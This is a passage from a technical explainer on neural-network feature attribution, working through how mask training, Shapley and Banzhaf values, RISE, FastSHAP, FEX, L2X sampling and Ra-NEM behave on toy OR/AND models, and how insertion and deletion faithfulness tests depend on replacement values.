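This objective is now quadratic in π. Its slope is −2(1−π) + 2λ, which is zero at π = 1−λ. At λ = 0.2, the best shared keep-probability is 0.8, where the objective is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. That is lower than the value for keeping both features (0.4) or neither (1), but higher than the 0.2 that separate gates would reach by keeping one.

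This 0.8 is a real optimum, so more training won't push it to 0 or 1. But it doesn't measure how strongly either feature affects the output. Raising λ to 0.5 lowers the score to 0.5, although the model and the input are the same. The score also depends on the number of interchangeable features. With n of them, the best shared value is 1 − λ^(1/(n−1)), which is 0.33 for five features at λ = 0.2. Each gate is open often enough that at least one feature probably gets through.

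Sharing a probe across sentences doesn't by itself make a graded score optimal. Suppose a word appears once per sentence, the probe has no access to the rest of the sentence, and hiding the word raises the loss by 1 in 30% of sentences and by nothing in the others. The slope of the average objective is λ − 0.3 for every keep-probability π. Training should therefore keep the word everywhere if λ is below 0.3 and drop it everywhere if λ is above 0.3. The score would not settle at 0.3, even though the word is needed in 30% of sentences. A graded value can give a lower objective than both 0 and 1 only if the keep-probability applies to two or more features of the same input.

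### Other sources of graded scores

A limit on the loss can also make a graded score optimal. Suppose hiding a word causes a divergence of 2.5 and the average divergence may not exceed 0.5, which is the limit that De Cao and colleagues set for sentiment classification. The smallest keep-probability that satisfies the limit is 0.8, since hiding the word in a fifth of draws produces exactly 0.5. (For a two-class classifier, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.5 would let a probability of 0.97 fall to about 0.53, so this is a loose limit. They allow 1 for question answering.)

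In this one-word example, the score rises with the word's effect. A word with a divergence of 5, for example, would need a keep-probability of 0.9. With several words, this connection mostly disappears. If the effects of hiding words add up, the optimiser first hides the words that add the least divergence, up to the permitted total. For two words with divergences of 2.5 and 5, the best scores are 0.8 and 1. However many words there are, at most one needs a fractional score, and the rest are either always kept or always hidden.

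DiffMask enforces its limit with an adjustable multiplier μ, which makes the fractional value hard to reach exactly. For the single word, the objective at a fixed μ is again linear in π, so π rises while μ is above a critical value and falls while μ is below it. Alternating updates tend to cycle around the correct values of π and μ without converging, so the reported score depends partly on when training stopped.

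Stopping early can matter even with a fixed penalty. In the OR model at λ = 0.2, the point (0.8, 0.8) has zero slope in both directions, although it isn't a minimum. If both scores start at 0.995 and follow exact gradients, they fall together to 0.8 and stay there. Sampling noise makes the scores differ, but the gap grows slowly. If gradient descent acts directly on π with a step size of 0.01, the gap grows by 1% per step near this point, so it takes about 230 steps to go from 0.02 to 0.2. A run stopped before then gives two similar, fairly high scores, whereas a longer run would give a 1 and a 0.

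The way a network computes γ can also limit the scores. DiffMask passes the probe's output through a tanh function, multiplies it by 10 and adds a learned bias. With the bias at its starting value of 5, γ stays above −5 and no single vote can have a keep-probability below 0.009, which hardly matters for a heatmap. But if γ were kept between −2 and 2, every gate would have a keep-probability between 0.16 and 0.91. A score based on one gate, as in the version of DiffMask that masks hidden states, could not fall below 0.16. A product of several votes still could, since three votes at 0.16 multiply to about 0.004.

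Averaging over depth produces another kind of graded score. In one of their heatmaps for question answering, De Cao and colleagues average each word's keep-probabilities over the layers whose hidden states the probes take as input. DiffMask uses 25 probes, one for the embeddings and one for each of the model's 24 layers. If a word is certain to be kept through the first 15 probes and certain to be dropped at the 16th, its average score is 0.6. This score measures how far up the network the word is kept, so it can be fractional even when every decision is all-or-nothing.

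Finally, some objectives reward uncertainty directly. Bian, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games*, choose keep-probabilities that maximise the average output divided by a temperature T, plus the entropy of the gates. Entropy is largest when each gate is a fair coin flip. The best keep-probabilities satisfy

πᵢ = σ(slope of the average output with respect to πᵢ / T)

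so they lie strictly between 0 and 1 whenever the slope is finite. Applied to the OR model with a charge of 0.2 per kept feature, the objective gives (0.60, 0.60) at T = 0.5. At T = 0.1 the symmetry breaks, and the best values are about (0.999, 0.12) or the reverse. As T approaches 0 the scores approach 0 or 1, barring ties, as Bian and colleagues note. They do not report these probabilities as the final scores. They convert them back with T·log(πᵢ/(1−πᵢ)), which recovers the slope itself, and the slope doesn't depend so directly on the chosen temperature.

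A trained score of 0.8 can therefore come from substitutes that share a probe, a tolerance, the design of the network, an entropy term, or stopping training too soon. A reader can't tell which from the scores alone, and also needs to know λ or m, whether gates share parameters within an input, and how much the scores change with more training.

### Averages over masks nobody trained

A different approach is to choose the mask distribution in advance and measure how the output changes when a feature is present. Let f(z) be the model's output for a given input under mask z, and let F(π) be the average of f(z) when each feature i is kept independently with probability πᵢ:

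F(π) = Σ f(z) · (product of πᵢ over kept features) · (product of 1−πᵢ over hidden features)

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ masks. Game theorists call F the multilinear extension of f. Guillermo Owen introduced it in 1972 for games in which players form coalitions. F is linear in each πᵢ when the others are fixed, and *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that only one such function agrees with f on every all-or-nothing mask. F therefore doesn't depend on how the network responds to partly hidden features. For the OR model, F is π₁ + π₂ − π₁π₂, even if the network computes z₁ + z₂² − z₁z₂² on fractional masks.

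The slope of F follows from the same split as before. Since

F = πᵢ·E[f | i kept] + (1−πᵢ)·E[f | i hidden]

the derivative is

∂F/∂πᵢ = E[f | i kept] − E[f | i hidden]

This is the average effect of adding feature i when each other feature is present with its own keep-probability. In the OR model, it is 1−π₂ for the first feature, because adding that feature changes the output only when the second is absent.

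Two well-known scores come from this derivative. The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power, is the derivative at π = ½ for every feature, so it gives all combinations of the other features equal weight. The Shapley value sets every keep-probability to the same number t and averages the derivative over t from 0 to 1. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem as

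Shapley value of i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂πᵢ(t, t, …, t) dt

For the OR model, the Banzhaf value is 1 − ½ = ½ and the Shapley value is the integral of 1−t, which is also ½. The equal contributions that Štrumbelj and Kononenko found for "1 OR 1" were Shapley values.

The Banzhaf and Shapley values differ when there are three substitutes. Adding one feature then matters only if both of the others are absent, so when each feature is kept with probability t, the derivative with respect to one feature's keep-probability is (1−t)². The Banzhaf value is this derivative at t = ½, which is ¼, and the Shapley value is its average over t from 0 to 1, which is ⅓. The three Banzhaf values add up to ¾, while the three Shapley values add up to 1, the full change in output between an empty mask and a full one. This property, called completeness, is one reason the Shapley value is popular, although Bian and colleagues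 argue that scores for machine learning don't always need it.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values also average over different distributions of masks. To sample a mask for the Shapley value, one draws a rate t uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps each feature independently with probability t. This makes every number of kept features equally likely. For one word in a 25-word review, three or fewer of the other 24 words are visible in 16% of draws. The Banzhaf value keeps each feature with probability 1/2, so this happens in only about one in 7,200 draws. If a model behaves strangely on very short fragments, that behavior will affect the Shapley value much more than the Banzhaf value.

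These averages are closely related to mask training. When the loss is 1 minus the output, binary-mask training follows the slope ∂F/∂πᵢ − λ, evaluated at the current keep-probabilities. A first step from π = ½ therefore moves each gate according to its Banzhaf value minus the penalty λ, which is the same for every gate. Bian and colleagues likewise note that, for their own objective, one step of their algorithm from ½ recovers the Banzhaf value exactly. Training then continues away from ½, where the Banzhaf value is defined, and each gate's slope changes as the gates of substitute features open or close.

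In practice the choice between averages may matter little. Bian and colleagues compared Banzhaf values, Shapley values and their own score on classifiers that predict income from 12 features of census data. For one prediction by a tree-based classifier, all three scores ranked the same two features highest, but the Shapley value ranked marital status fourth while the other two ranked it third. Attribution methods from different families disagree much more. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

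Averaging over masks also leaves open how to hide a feature. Suppose again that two binary features always agree and the model outputs the first one, and that both equal 1. If replacement values come from each feature's own distribution, the Shapley values are ½ and 0. If they come from the distribution conditioned on the kept features, both values are ¼, so half of the credit goes to a feature that the model never uses.

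### What RISE measures

RISE is a popular method for images that looks like mask training in reverse: it draws random masks, runs the classifier on each one, and adds up the masks with the class probabilities as weights. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's score as the average output over masks that keep the pixel,

Sᵢ = E[f | i kept]

so the method needs only the classifier's output and no gradients. The definition contains no comparison with masks that hide the pixel, but such a comparison is implicit in it. Rearranging the formula for F gives

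Sᵢ = F + (1−πᵢ)·∂F/∂πᵢ

If all keep-probabilities are equal, F and 1−πᵢ are the same for every pixel, so RISE with binary masks ranks pixels in the same order as the derivative does. At π = ½, this is the Banzhaf ranking.

RISE scores differ in size from the derivatives. In the OR model with π = ½, both features score 1, since keeping either one is enough. A third feature that the model ignores would have a derivative of 0 but a RISE score of 0.75, which is F, the average output over all masks. A RISE score therefore means little until one subtracts F from it. Dividing the difference by 1−π gives the derivative. This takes no extra runs of the model because the same masks provide an estimate of F.

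The two-feature models show how far the scores can differ. In the AND model, the output is 1 only if both features are present.

| Score | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one feature at a time | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Trained binary mask, λ = 0.2 | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Trained with one shared π, λ = 0.2 | (0.8, 0.8) | (1, 1) |
| RISE with binary masks, π = ½ | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |
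| Banzhaf value | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

Every row is calculated correctly. Mask training searches for a small set of features that is enough for the output, and the OR model has two such sets. The Shapley value divides the change in output among the features, and the division is the same whether either feature is enough alone or both are needed. The Shapley values (½, ½) therefore don't show whether one feature would be enough alone, but the trained mask does.

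In practice, RISE masks have fractional entries. Petsiuk and colleagues sample a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it to the size of the image with smooth interpolation, and shift it at random. They do this because masking pixels independently has adversarial effects on the classifier, and there are too many such masks to sample well. Covert and colleagues point out that one has to ignore the enlargement to read a pixel's score as the average prediction when that pixel is included. With fractional entries, a mask that leaves the pixel half visible gets half the weight. Neighbouring pixels also appear and disappear together, so a pixel gets credit for its surroundings. The link to the Banzhaf value therefore holds only approximately, and for grid cells rather than for individual pixels.

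Sampling adds error of its own. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, adapt RISE to networks that output a representation instead of a class, and weight each mask by how similar the representations of the masked and full images are. They prove that N masks estimate one pixel's average to within an error t, except with probability δ, if

N ≥ −ln(δ/2) / (2t²)

They use 3,000 masks and say that this ensures an error below 0.01 with probability 0.99. But by their formula, 3,000 masks only guarantee an error below about 0.03, and getting below 0.01 would take nearly 26,500 masks. This bound covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller. However, RISE also divides by the average mask value, so with π = ½ the bound doubles to about 0.06, which could easily exceed the difference between the scores of two regions of a photograph.

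Part of this error is avoidable. If a classifier outputs 0.75 for every input, no pixel matters. By chance, though, some pixels will be visible in slightly more than half of 3,000 binary masks and others in slightly fewer. Because RISE divides by the expected frequency rather than the observed one, its scores for this classifier would vary from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Dividing by each pixel's observed frequency would give every pixel a score of exactly 0.75.

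### One run on the average mask

Running the model once on the average mask (½, ½) takes much less compute than averaging its outputs over random masks, but the two results can differ. Suppose a model outputs 1 when z₁ + z₂ is at least 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The average mask has a sum of 1, so the model outputs 0. One in four random masks keeps both features and gives an output of 1, so the average output over random masks is ¼. If the threshold is 1 instead of 1.5, the average mask gives 1 and the average output is ¾, so the single run overestimates the average instead of underestimating it.

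The shortcut is exact when the output is linear in each mask entry, as with z₁z₂, but there is no general reason to expect this of neural networks on partly hidden inputs. A fitted continuous mask of (0.5, 0.5) is therefore not evidence of what happens when each feature is present half of the time. Similarly, running a classifier on noise-free gates tests one fractional input, which may be unlike any scored during training.

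### Networks that predict an average

Averages over masks are slow to compute for each new input, so researchers have trained networks to predict them. Like DiffMask's probes or an amortised mask generator, these networks take an input and return one number per feature in a single pass. They differ in their target. For a Shapley value, the model being explained, the input and the way of hiding features determine the correct answer before training starts, so the network's prediction can be right or wrong.

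Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid computing any Shapley values for training. They use an old result that Shapley values are the solution of a weighted least-squares problem. Let φ be the explainer's scores for one input. At each step, FastSHAP draws a mask z, measures how much the output rises above its value on the empty mask, and compares the rise with the sum of the scores of the kept features:

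(f(z) − f(0) − Σ zᵢφᵢ)²

The masks come from a distribution that favours very small and very large sets of features. With 12 features, a sampled set is about 3.3 times as likely to contain one feature as six. The scores must add up to f(1) − f(0), the full change from the empty mask (0) to the full mask (1).

In the OR model, the only masks between empty and full keep one feature, and each gives a rise of 1. Without that constraint, minimising the squared error would give scores of (1, 1). Requiring them to add up to 1 gives (½, ½), the Shapley values. FastSHAP enforces the constraint by spreading any shortfall equally among the features. If the network predicts (0.6, 0.2), the shortfall is 0.2 and the corrected scores are (0.7, 0.3). Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction brings the estimates closer to the true values. Here the squared distance from (½, ½) falls from 0.10 to 0.08.

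With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best possible explainer outputs exact Shapley values. To see how close training gets, Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP's output with estimates from KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, run until it converged. On datasets of news articles, census records and company bankruptcies, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy. This is strong evidence that the network learns the intended quantity. However, the comparison leaves out the compute used in training. The smallest of the three problems also didn't need an approximation, because the census data has 12 features and 4,096 evaluations give the exact answer.

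By default, FastSHAP explains a surrogate model trained to reproduce the classifier's outputs on masked inputs. Its scores then measure the information each feature carries, as in the conditional version of the two-feature example above. The method doesn't require a surrogate. On a bank-marketing dataset, it was also accurate when hidden features were drawn from their marginal distribution or set to fixed baseline values.

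Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) use a simpler method in *Stochastic Amortization*. They compute a quick, noisy estimate of the scores for each training input and train a network to predict it with squared error. The network learns the average of its labels, so noise that averages to zero doesn't bias the scores it learns to predict.

A standard way to estimate Shapley values is to add the features in random order and credit each one with the change it causes. In the OR model, the feature added first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so every label is (1, 0) or (0, 1), just like the masks that training finds for this model. Neither label is close to the correct answer, (½, ½), but each occurs half of the time, so a network trained on many of them learns that answer. Random ordering guarantees this even split, but a mask optimiser does not. If fitted masks kept the first feature in 70% of runs,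 a network trained to predict them would learn (0.7, 0.3), which reflects how the optimiser behaves.

Covert and colleagues prove more generally that noise in the labels slows training but doesn't change which function is best, while a systematic error in the labels remains in the predictions however long training lasts. Their theory therefore predicts that SGD-Shapley, a fast estimator, will produce poor labels because its bias is not negligible. KernelSHAP's bias shrinks as it uses more samples, so its estimates are suitable labels. The method also works for Banzhaf values, which have an unbiased estimator that reuses every model run for every feature.

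### A policy-gradient explainer

*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) describes FEX, a method that seems to combine the two approaches. An explainer network outputs a keep-probability for every feature, as in mask training, and the paper presents these probabilities as an estimate of an average over all masks. The OR model is a simple way to test whether they estimate that average.

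The average divides credit for the output equally among the kept features, so if a mask z keeps K features, each receives f(z)/K. A feature's attribution is the sum of its credits over all masks that keep it. Pan and colleagues rewrite this sum as an expectation. If one draws masks with probability p(z) proportional to f(z)/K, a feature's attribution is proportional to the probability that the mask keeps the feature.

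| Mask | Output | Credit f(z)/K | Probability p(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | ½ | 0.2 |

The empty mask has no output and no features, so its credit is 0/0, which is taken here as 0. Under p, each feature is kept with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. An explainer that recovered the expectation would therefore output (0.6, 0.6).

FEX trains the explainer with a policy gradient, the reinforcement learning technique to which REINFORCE belongs. It samples masks from the explainer's keep-probabilities, uses f(z)/K as the reward, and raises the average reward. For the OR model, that average is

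π₁(1−π₂) + π₂(1−π₁) + ½π₁π₂ = π₁ + π₂ − 1.5π₁π₂

The average reward is again linear in each keep-probability, so an all-or-nothing mask is optimal. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) earn an average reward of 1, while (0.6, 0.6) earns 0.66. Even if both features had to have the same score, the best score would be ⅔, not 0.6. Maximising the average reward finds a mask where p is highest, but it doesn't make the explainer's distribution resemble p.

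FEX also adds an entropy term to encourage exploration, which produces graded scores. At an entropy weight of 0.25, the best shared score for the OR model is 0.60, but with separate scores the optimum is about (0.96, 0.15) or the reverse. In the AND model, where the named expectation is (1, 1), the same weight gives 0.84 for both features. No single weight corrects the mismatch, because the entropy term pulls every score towards ½ whatever the expectation is.

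One could recover the expectation by drawing masks with fair coin flips, weighting each by f(z)/K, and training the explainer to maximize the masks' weighted log-probability. For independent gates, the best keep-probabilities are exactly the expectations under p.

It isn't obvious that this would improve the explanations. If the OR model has a third feature that doesn't affect its output, the expectation gives that feature 0.35, against 0.61 for each of the other two, because every successful mask that includes the feature gives it a share of the credit. The reward that FEX actually maximises is highest for a mask that drops the irrelevant feature, since keeping it only divides the credit further. Pan and colleagues report that FEX cuts inference time by more than 97% compared with traditional model-agnostic methods, while producing high-quality explanations. Those results could hold for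 its scores as trained masks, where training selects arbitrarily between features that can substitute for each other.

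## Ranking inputs and testing the ranking

A heatmap usually ranks words or pixels by importance. A mask trained to find a small set of features that preserves the output gives every feature in the set the same value, so it doesn't rank them. Suppose a model outputs 0.6z₁ + 0.3z₂ + 0.1z₃ and the mask may keep two features. The best mask is (1, 1, 0), and it would still be the best if the first two coefficients were swapped.

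One way to rank features is to find the best set of each size and order the features by when they join. In this model the best sets are the first feature, then the first two, then all three, so this gives the right ranking. But the best sets are not always nested. Suppose another model outputs 1 when its first two features are both present. Otherwise it outputs 0.6 if the third is present and 0 if it is not. The best single feature is the third, but the best pair is the first two. No ranking can produce both sets, so the top features in any single heatmap will differ from the best set for at least one size.

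### Sampling a fixed number of features

Sampling masks of a fixed size brings training closer to a ranking, because the sampler needs a weight for every feature and weights can be sorted. L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Learning to Explain* (not the later vision-transformer method of the same name), works this way. Its selector gives each feature a probability pᵢ, and one draw from the Concrete distribution is

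Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where each gᵢ is independent Gumbel noise, computed as −log(−log u) from a uniform random number u. The entries add up to 1, and at L2X's temperature of 0.1 one feature usually gets most of the total. To keep up to k features, L2X makes k independent draws and gives each feature the largest value it received in any of them:

zᵢ = max(Cᵢ in draw 1, …, Cᵢ in draw k)

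After training, L2X drops the noise and keeps the k features with the largest weights.

Independent draws can pick the same feature more than once. With 100 equally likely features, the chance that ten draws pick ten different ones is

0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.91 = 0.63

so at least one feature repeats about 37% of the time. The average mask still keeps 9.6 features, which is a small loss, but the problem grows as the selector learns. If the selector has found the right ten features and gives each a probability of 0.1, ten draws cover only 6.5 of them on average, and cover all ten about once in 2,800 masks. The predictor then trains almost entirely on incomplete sets, while the final explanation always contains all ten.

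*Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) gives the example of a six-word review, "read the book forget the movie". L2X was allowed ten words, enough to keep the whole review, but it left some out, and the sentiment model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Ten uniform draws with replacement from six words miss at least one of them 73% of the time.

### The Gumbel top-k trick

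The remedy is to draw the noise once for each feature, add it to log pᵢ, and keep the k largest sums, so that every mask contains k different features. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, call this the Gumbel top-k trick and credit it to a 2014 blog post by Vieira. They prove it is equivalent to picking features one after another without replacement. The first pick follows the probabilities pᵢ, and each later pick follows the same probabilities, rescaled over the remaining features.

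Here is one draw for four features, using the probabilities from a small test by Xie and Ermon:

| Feature | Probability p | log p | Noise g | Sum | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 1.50 | −0.80 | 1st |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.19 | −1.80 | 4th |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.37 | −0.84 | 2nd |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.48 | −1.39 | 3rd |

For k = 2 the mask keeps features 1 and 3, and for k = 3 it adds feature 4. A single draw of noise therefore orders all the features, and each mask contains all the smaller ones.

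Kool and colleagues point out that pᵢ is not the probability that feature i is kept. For k = 2, the four features are kept with probabilities 0.23, 0.44, 0.61 and 0.72. The last feature has four times the weight of the first but is only about three times as likely to be kept. If k equals the number of features, every feature is kept with probability 1.

Choosing the k largest sums is also a step function with no useful slope. Xie and Ermon replace it with k rounds of softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. After each round, they add log(1 − share) to each feature's score, which lowers the scores of features already chosen. The mask is the sum of the shares from all k rounds, and it approaches the exact mask of k ones as the softmax temperature approaches 0.

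At ordinary temperatures the approximation can be crude. Suppose there are two features with scores of 1 and 2, and k = 2, so the right mask is (1, 1). Xie and Ermon note that a temperature of 0.4 gives (1.05, 0.95), which reverses the order of the scores. They prove that this can't happen at temperatures of 1 or more. But by their formula, a temperature of 1 gives about (0.77, 1.23), so the mask would scale the second feature to 123% of its normal strength.

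Replacing L2X's sampler in this way raised accuracy on film reviews from 90.7% to 91.7% when the explainer selected words, and from 82.9% to 83.2% when it selected sentences. Accuracy here measures how well the selected text reproduces the sentiment model's original predictions. The gain may be modest because L2X's repeated draws affect only its training. Neither sampler fully solves the ranking problem, because the order of the top ten words stops affecting the loss once they are well ahead of the rest.

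### Insertion and deletion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues defined two curves for testing a ranking. The deletion curve tracks the model's output as features are removed from the full input one step at a time, most important first. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts from a blank input and adds features in the same order, and a large area is better. Neither curve needs human labels, which Petsiuk and colleagues saw as an advantage because a classifier may well recognise a car by the road under it.

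In the OR model, the insertion curve is 0, 1, 1 and the deletion curve is 1, 1, 0. The output stays at 1 when only the first feature is kept, and also when only that feature is removed. With straight lines between the points, both areas are 0.75. No ranking of this model's features can achieve a better deletion area, even though 0.75 looks poor. Scores are therefore comparable only for the same model and input. Sarpong and Commey describe a faithful ranking as one that beats a random order.

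Adding a third feature that the model ignores makes the difference between the curves visible:

| Ranking, most important first | Insertion curve | Deletion curve |
|---|---|---|
| first, second, ignored | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| first, ignored, second | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| ignored, first, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Insertion gives the maximum score to a ranking that places an irrelevant feature above a real substitute. Deletion detects that mistake but can't distinguish the last two rankings. The area under the deletion curve is 0.50 for the first ranking and 0.83 for the other two.

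Petsiuk and colleagues also use a different replacement value for each curve. They start insertion from a blurred image, because an oval region revealed on a plain canvas can look like a balloon to the classifier. They set deleted pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

### Training on masks of random size

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to maximise the area under the insertion curve directly. They use the fact that this area is the model's average output when the mask keeps the top k features and every k is equally likely. The order of the features matters because k varies. In the model 0.6z₁ + 0.3z₂ + 0.1z₃, swapping the first two features in the ranking leaves the output at 0.9 when k = 2, but lowers the average over k = 1, 2 and 3 from 0.83 to 0.73.

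The method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier frozen. Like DiffMask's probes, its masking network reads the classifier's hidden representations, and it outputs one score for each of the 50,176 pixel positions. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Add Gumbel noise to the scores and sort them.
2. Choose k at random, set the top k mask entries to 1 and the rest to 0.
3. Replace the hidden pixels with zeros, a blurred copy or random noise, choosing among the three at random.
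4. Run the classifier and raise the probability of the class it originally predicted.

The classifier receives only binary masks. To compute gradients, Ra-NEM replaces the hard cut with a sigmoid of the difference between each noisy score and the score at the cut. This is a straight-through gate, so its gradient estimates have the usual bias. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at the cut and 0.018 four units away, so with a fixed k, the scores of pixels far from the cut would get very small gradients. A random k moves the cut up and down the ranking, which gives pixels at different ranks larger gradients when the cut is near them.

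The noise also helps with substitutes. In the OR model with an ignored feature, the average output at k = 1 is 1 minus the probability that the ignored feature comes first. If all scores start equal, exact gradients therefore raise both substitutes' scores equally and lower the ignored feature's score, even though insertion without noise would not penalize ranking the ignored feature second.

Running the classifier for every size k would be too slow, so Møller and colleagues divide the range of sizes into six equal parts and draw one k from each. If the output only rises as pixels are added, the estimate is always within 1/6 of the true area. Using one size per image instead of six lowered the final score on ResNet-50 from 0.607 to 0.520, while using eight raised it to 0.617. Training with six sizes took 700 seconds on 10,000 images.

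### A deletion formula that runs backwards

The deletion formula in Møller and colleagues' paper keeps the d − i most important of the d features after i removals. It therefore removes the least important features first, although the accompanying sentence describes removal in order of decreasing relevance, as in the usual deletion test. With this formula, the insertion area equals 1 minus the deletion area when both curves use the same replacement value, so improving one improves the other, as they state. This relation does not hold for the usual deletion test.

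Removing the least important features first produces the same masked inputs as insertion, in reverse order, so it adds no information. For the OR model with an ignored feature, the model outputs 1, 1, 1, 0 whether the second substitute ranks above or below the ignored feature. The usual deletion test gives different curves for those two rankings because it removes the top-ranked features first and runs the model on the rest.

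Even with the printed formula, the equality is not exact, because the two averages include different end points. This can shift the result by up to 1/d, which is negligible for 50,176 pixels. But in the two-feature OR model, the formulas give an insertion area of 1 and a deletion area of 0.5, not 0.

Ra-NEM's training loss likewise always keeps the top k pixels and masks the rest. The option that Møller and colleagues call "deletion" hides the same pixels as the insertion option but replaces them with a different value. Ra-NEM is therefore trained for insertion, and its theory gives no direct reason to expect good results on the usual deletion test.

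### Results on four classifiers

Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM and eight other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their faithfulness score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, with blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. These are the scores for Ra-NEM and six of the others:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
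| Information-bottleneck attribution | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | not tested | 0.455 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but only fifth on VGG16. Its average is high largely because it is consistent, whereas RISE does well on two of the networks and poorly on the other two. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts each ranking in one pass, without checking it against the classifier's output on that image.

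The average for information-bottleneck attribution covers only the three convolutional networks, on which Ra-NEM averages 0.490. According to a footnote, NEMt, an earlier method from the same group, was evaluated on only two models, but its faithfulness average covers all four. The paper separately compares Ra-NEM's score on ResNet-50 alone (0.607) with the averages of improved gradient methods over all four classifiers, which exaggerates the gap.

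Møller and colleagues acknowledge that NEMt and extremal perturbations were also at a disadvantage, because those methods are designed to find a sufficient set, not to rank its members. The extremal masks were fixed at 10% of the image.

The ResNet-50 result seems fairly stable. Five repeat training runs scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all slightly below the headline figure but above RISE's 0.568. Ra-NEM's clearest advantage is speed, averaging 0.004 seconds per explanation compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE.

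### How much depends on the replacement value

Møller and colleagues repeated the ConvNeXt test with the same replacement value for both curves:

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

Blur cuts Ra-NEM's score by almost half and its lead over RISE from 0.199 to 0.063. Møller and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods appears stable, which is true within this table. Ra-NEM also ranks first in the main results for the same network, which combine blur and zeros. But there integrated gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253, so the order of those two methods depends on the protocol.

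Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a larger study, *Back to the Baseline*. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 images and a range of replacement values. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement value. Insertion rankings, which they tested with 11 replacements, were much more stable.

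The stability of insertion is poor evidence in its favour. Picard and colleagues measured how far each masked image lay from the training data in the network's representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from that data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images closer to it. They argue that insertion mostly rewards whichever method brings the image back towards the training data fastest, regardless of the replacement used. This matters for Ra-NEM, which trains on the insertion objective.

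*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason, since deletion starts at the image under study and insertion starts far from it. It also observes that spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion and sharp maps on deletion. Subtracting one area from the other, as Møller and colleagues do, gives weight to both kinds of map but can hide which test a method passed.

Even for a linear model, the choice of replacement values can reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose f = x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is (6, 1). Setting each feature to zero changes the output by 6 and 3, so the first matters more. If we instead replace the features with their averages in the data, and those are 5.5 and 0, the changes are 0.5 and 3, so the second matters more. Picard and colleagues prove a related result for linear models. Integrated gradients and RISE are optimal when the test sets features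 to zero, but plain gradients are optimal when it adds uniform noise to each feature. The noise result is less surprising than it seems, because adding noise to a feature doesn't remove it.

Picard and colleagues found no existing replacement that both removed information and kept images close to the training data. They propose generating an image for which all outputs of the network's second-to-last layer are close to zero. This improves the trade-off, but it makes the replacement depend on the network, so two networks' scores no longer come from the same test.

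Published scores for text need the same care. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes or adds 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted label flips, rather than the label's probability. With flips, a high deletion area and a low insertion area are good, the opposite of Petsiuk and colleagues' convention. A change in probability that never flips the label also does not affect the score.

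### When a method trains on its own test

One objection to Ra-NEM is that a method trained to maximise a score will score well whether or not its rankings are good explanations. Møller and colleagues reply that insertion and deletion curves are already the accepted measure of faithfulness, so optimising them is a principled way to produce an explanation. This shows that the choice of objective is not arbitrary, but the score can no longer serve as independent evidence for the method.

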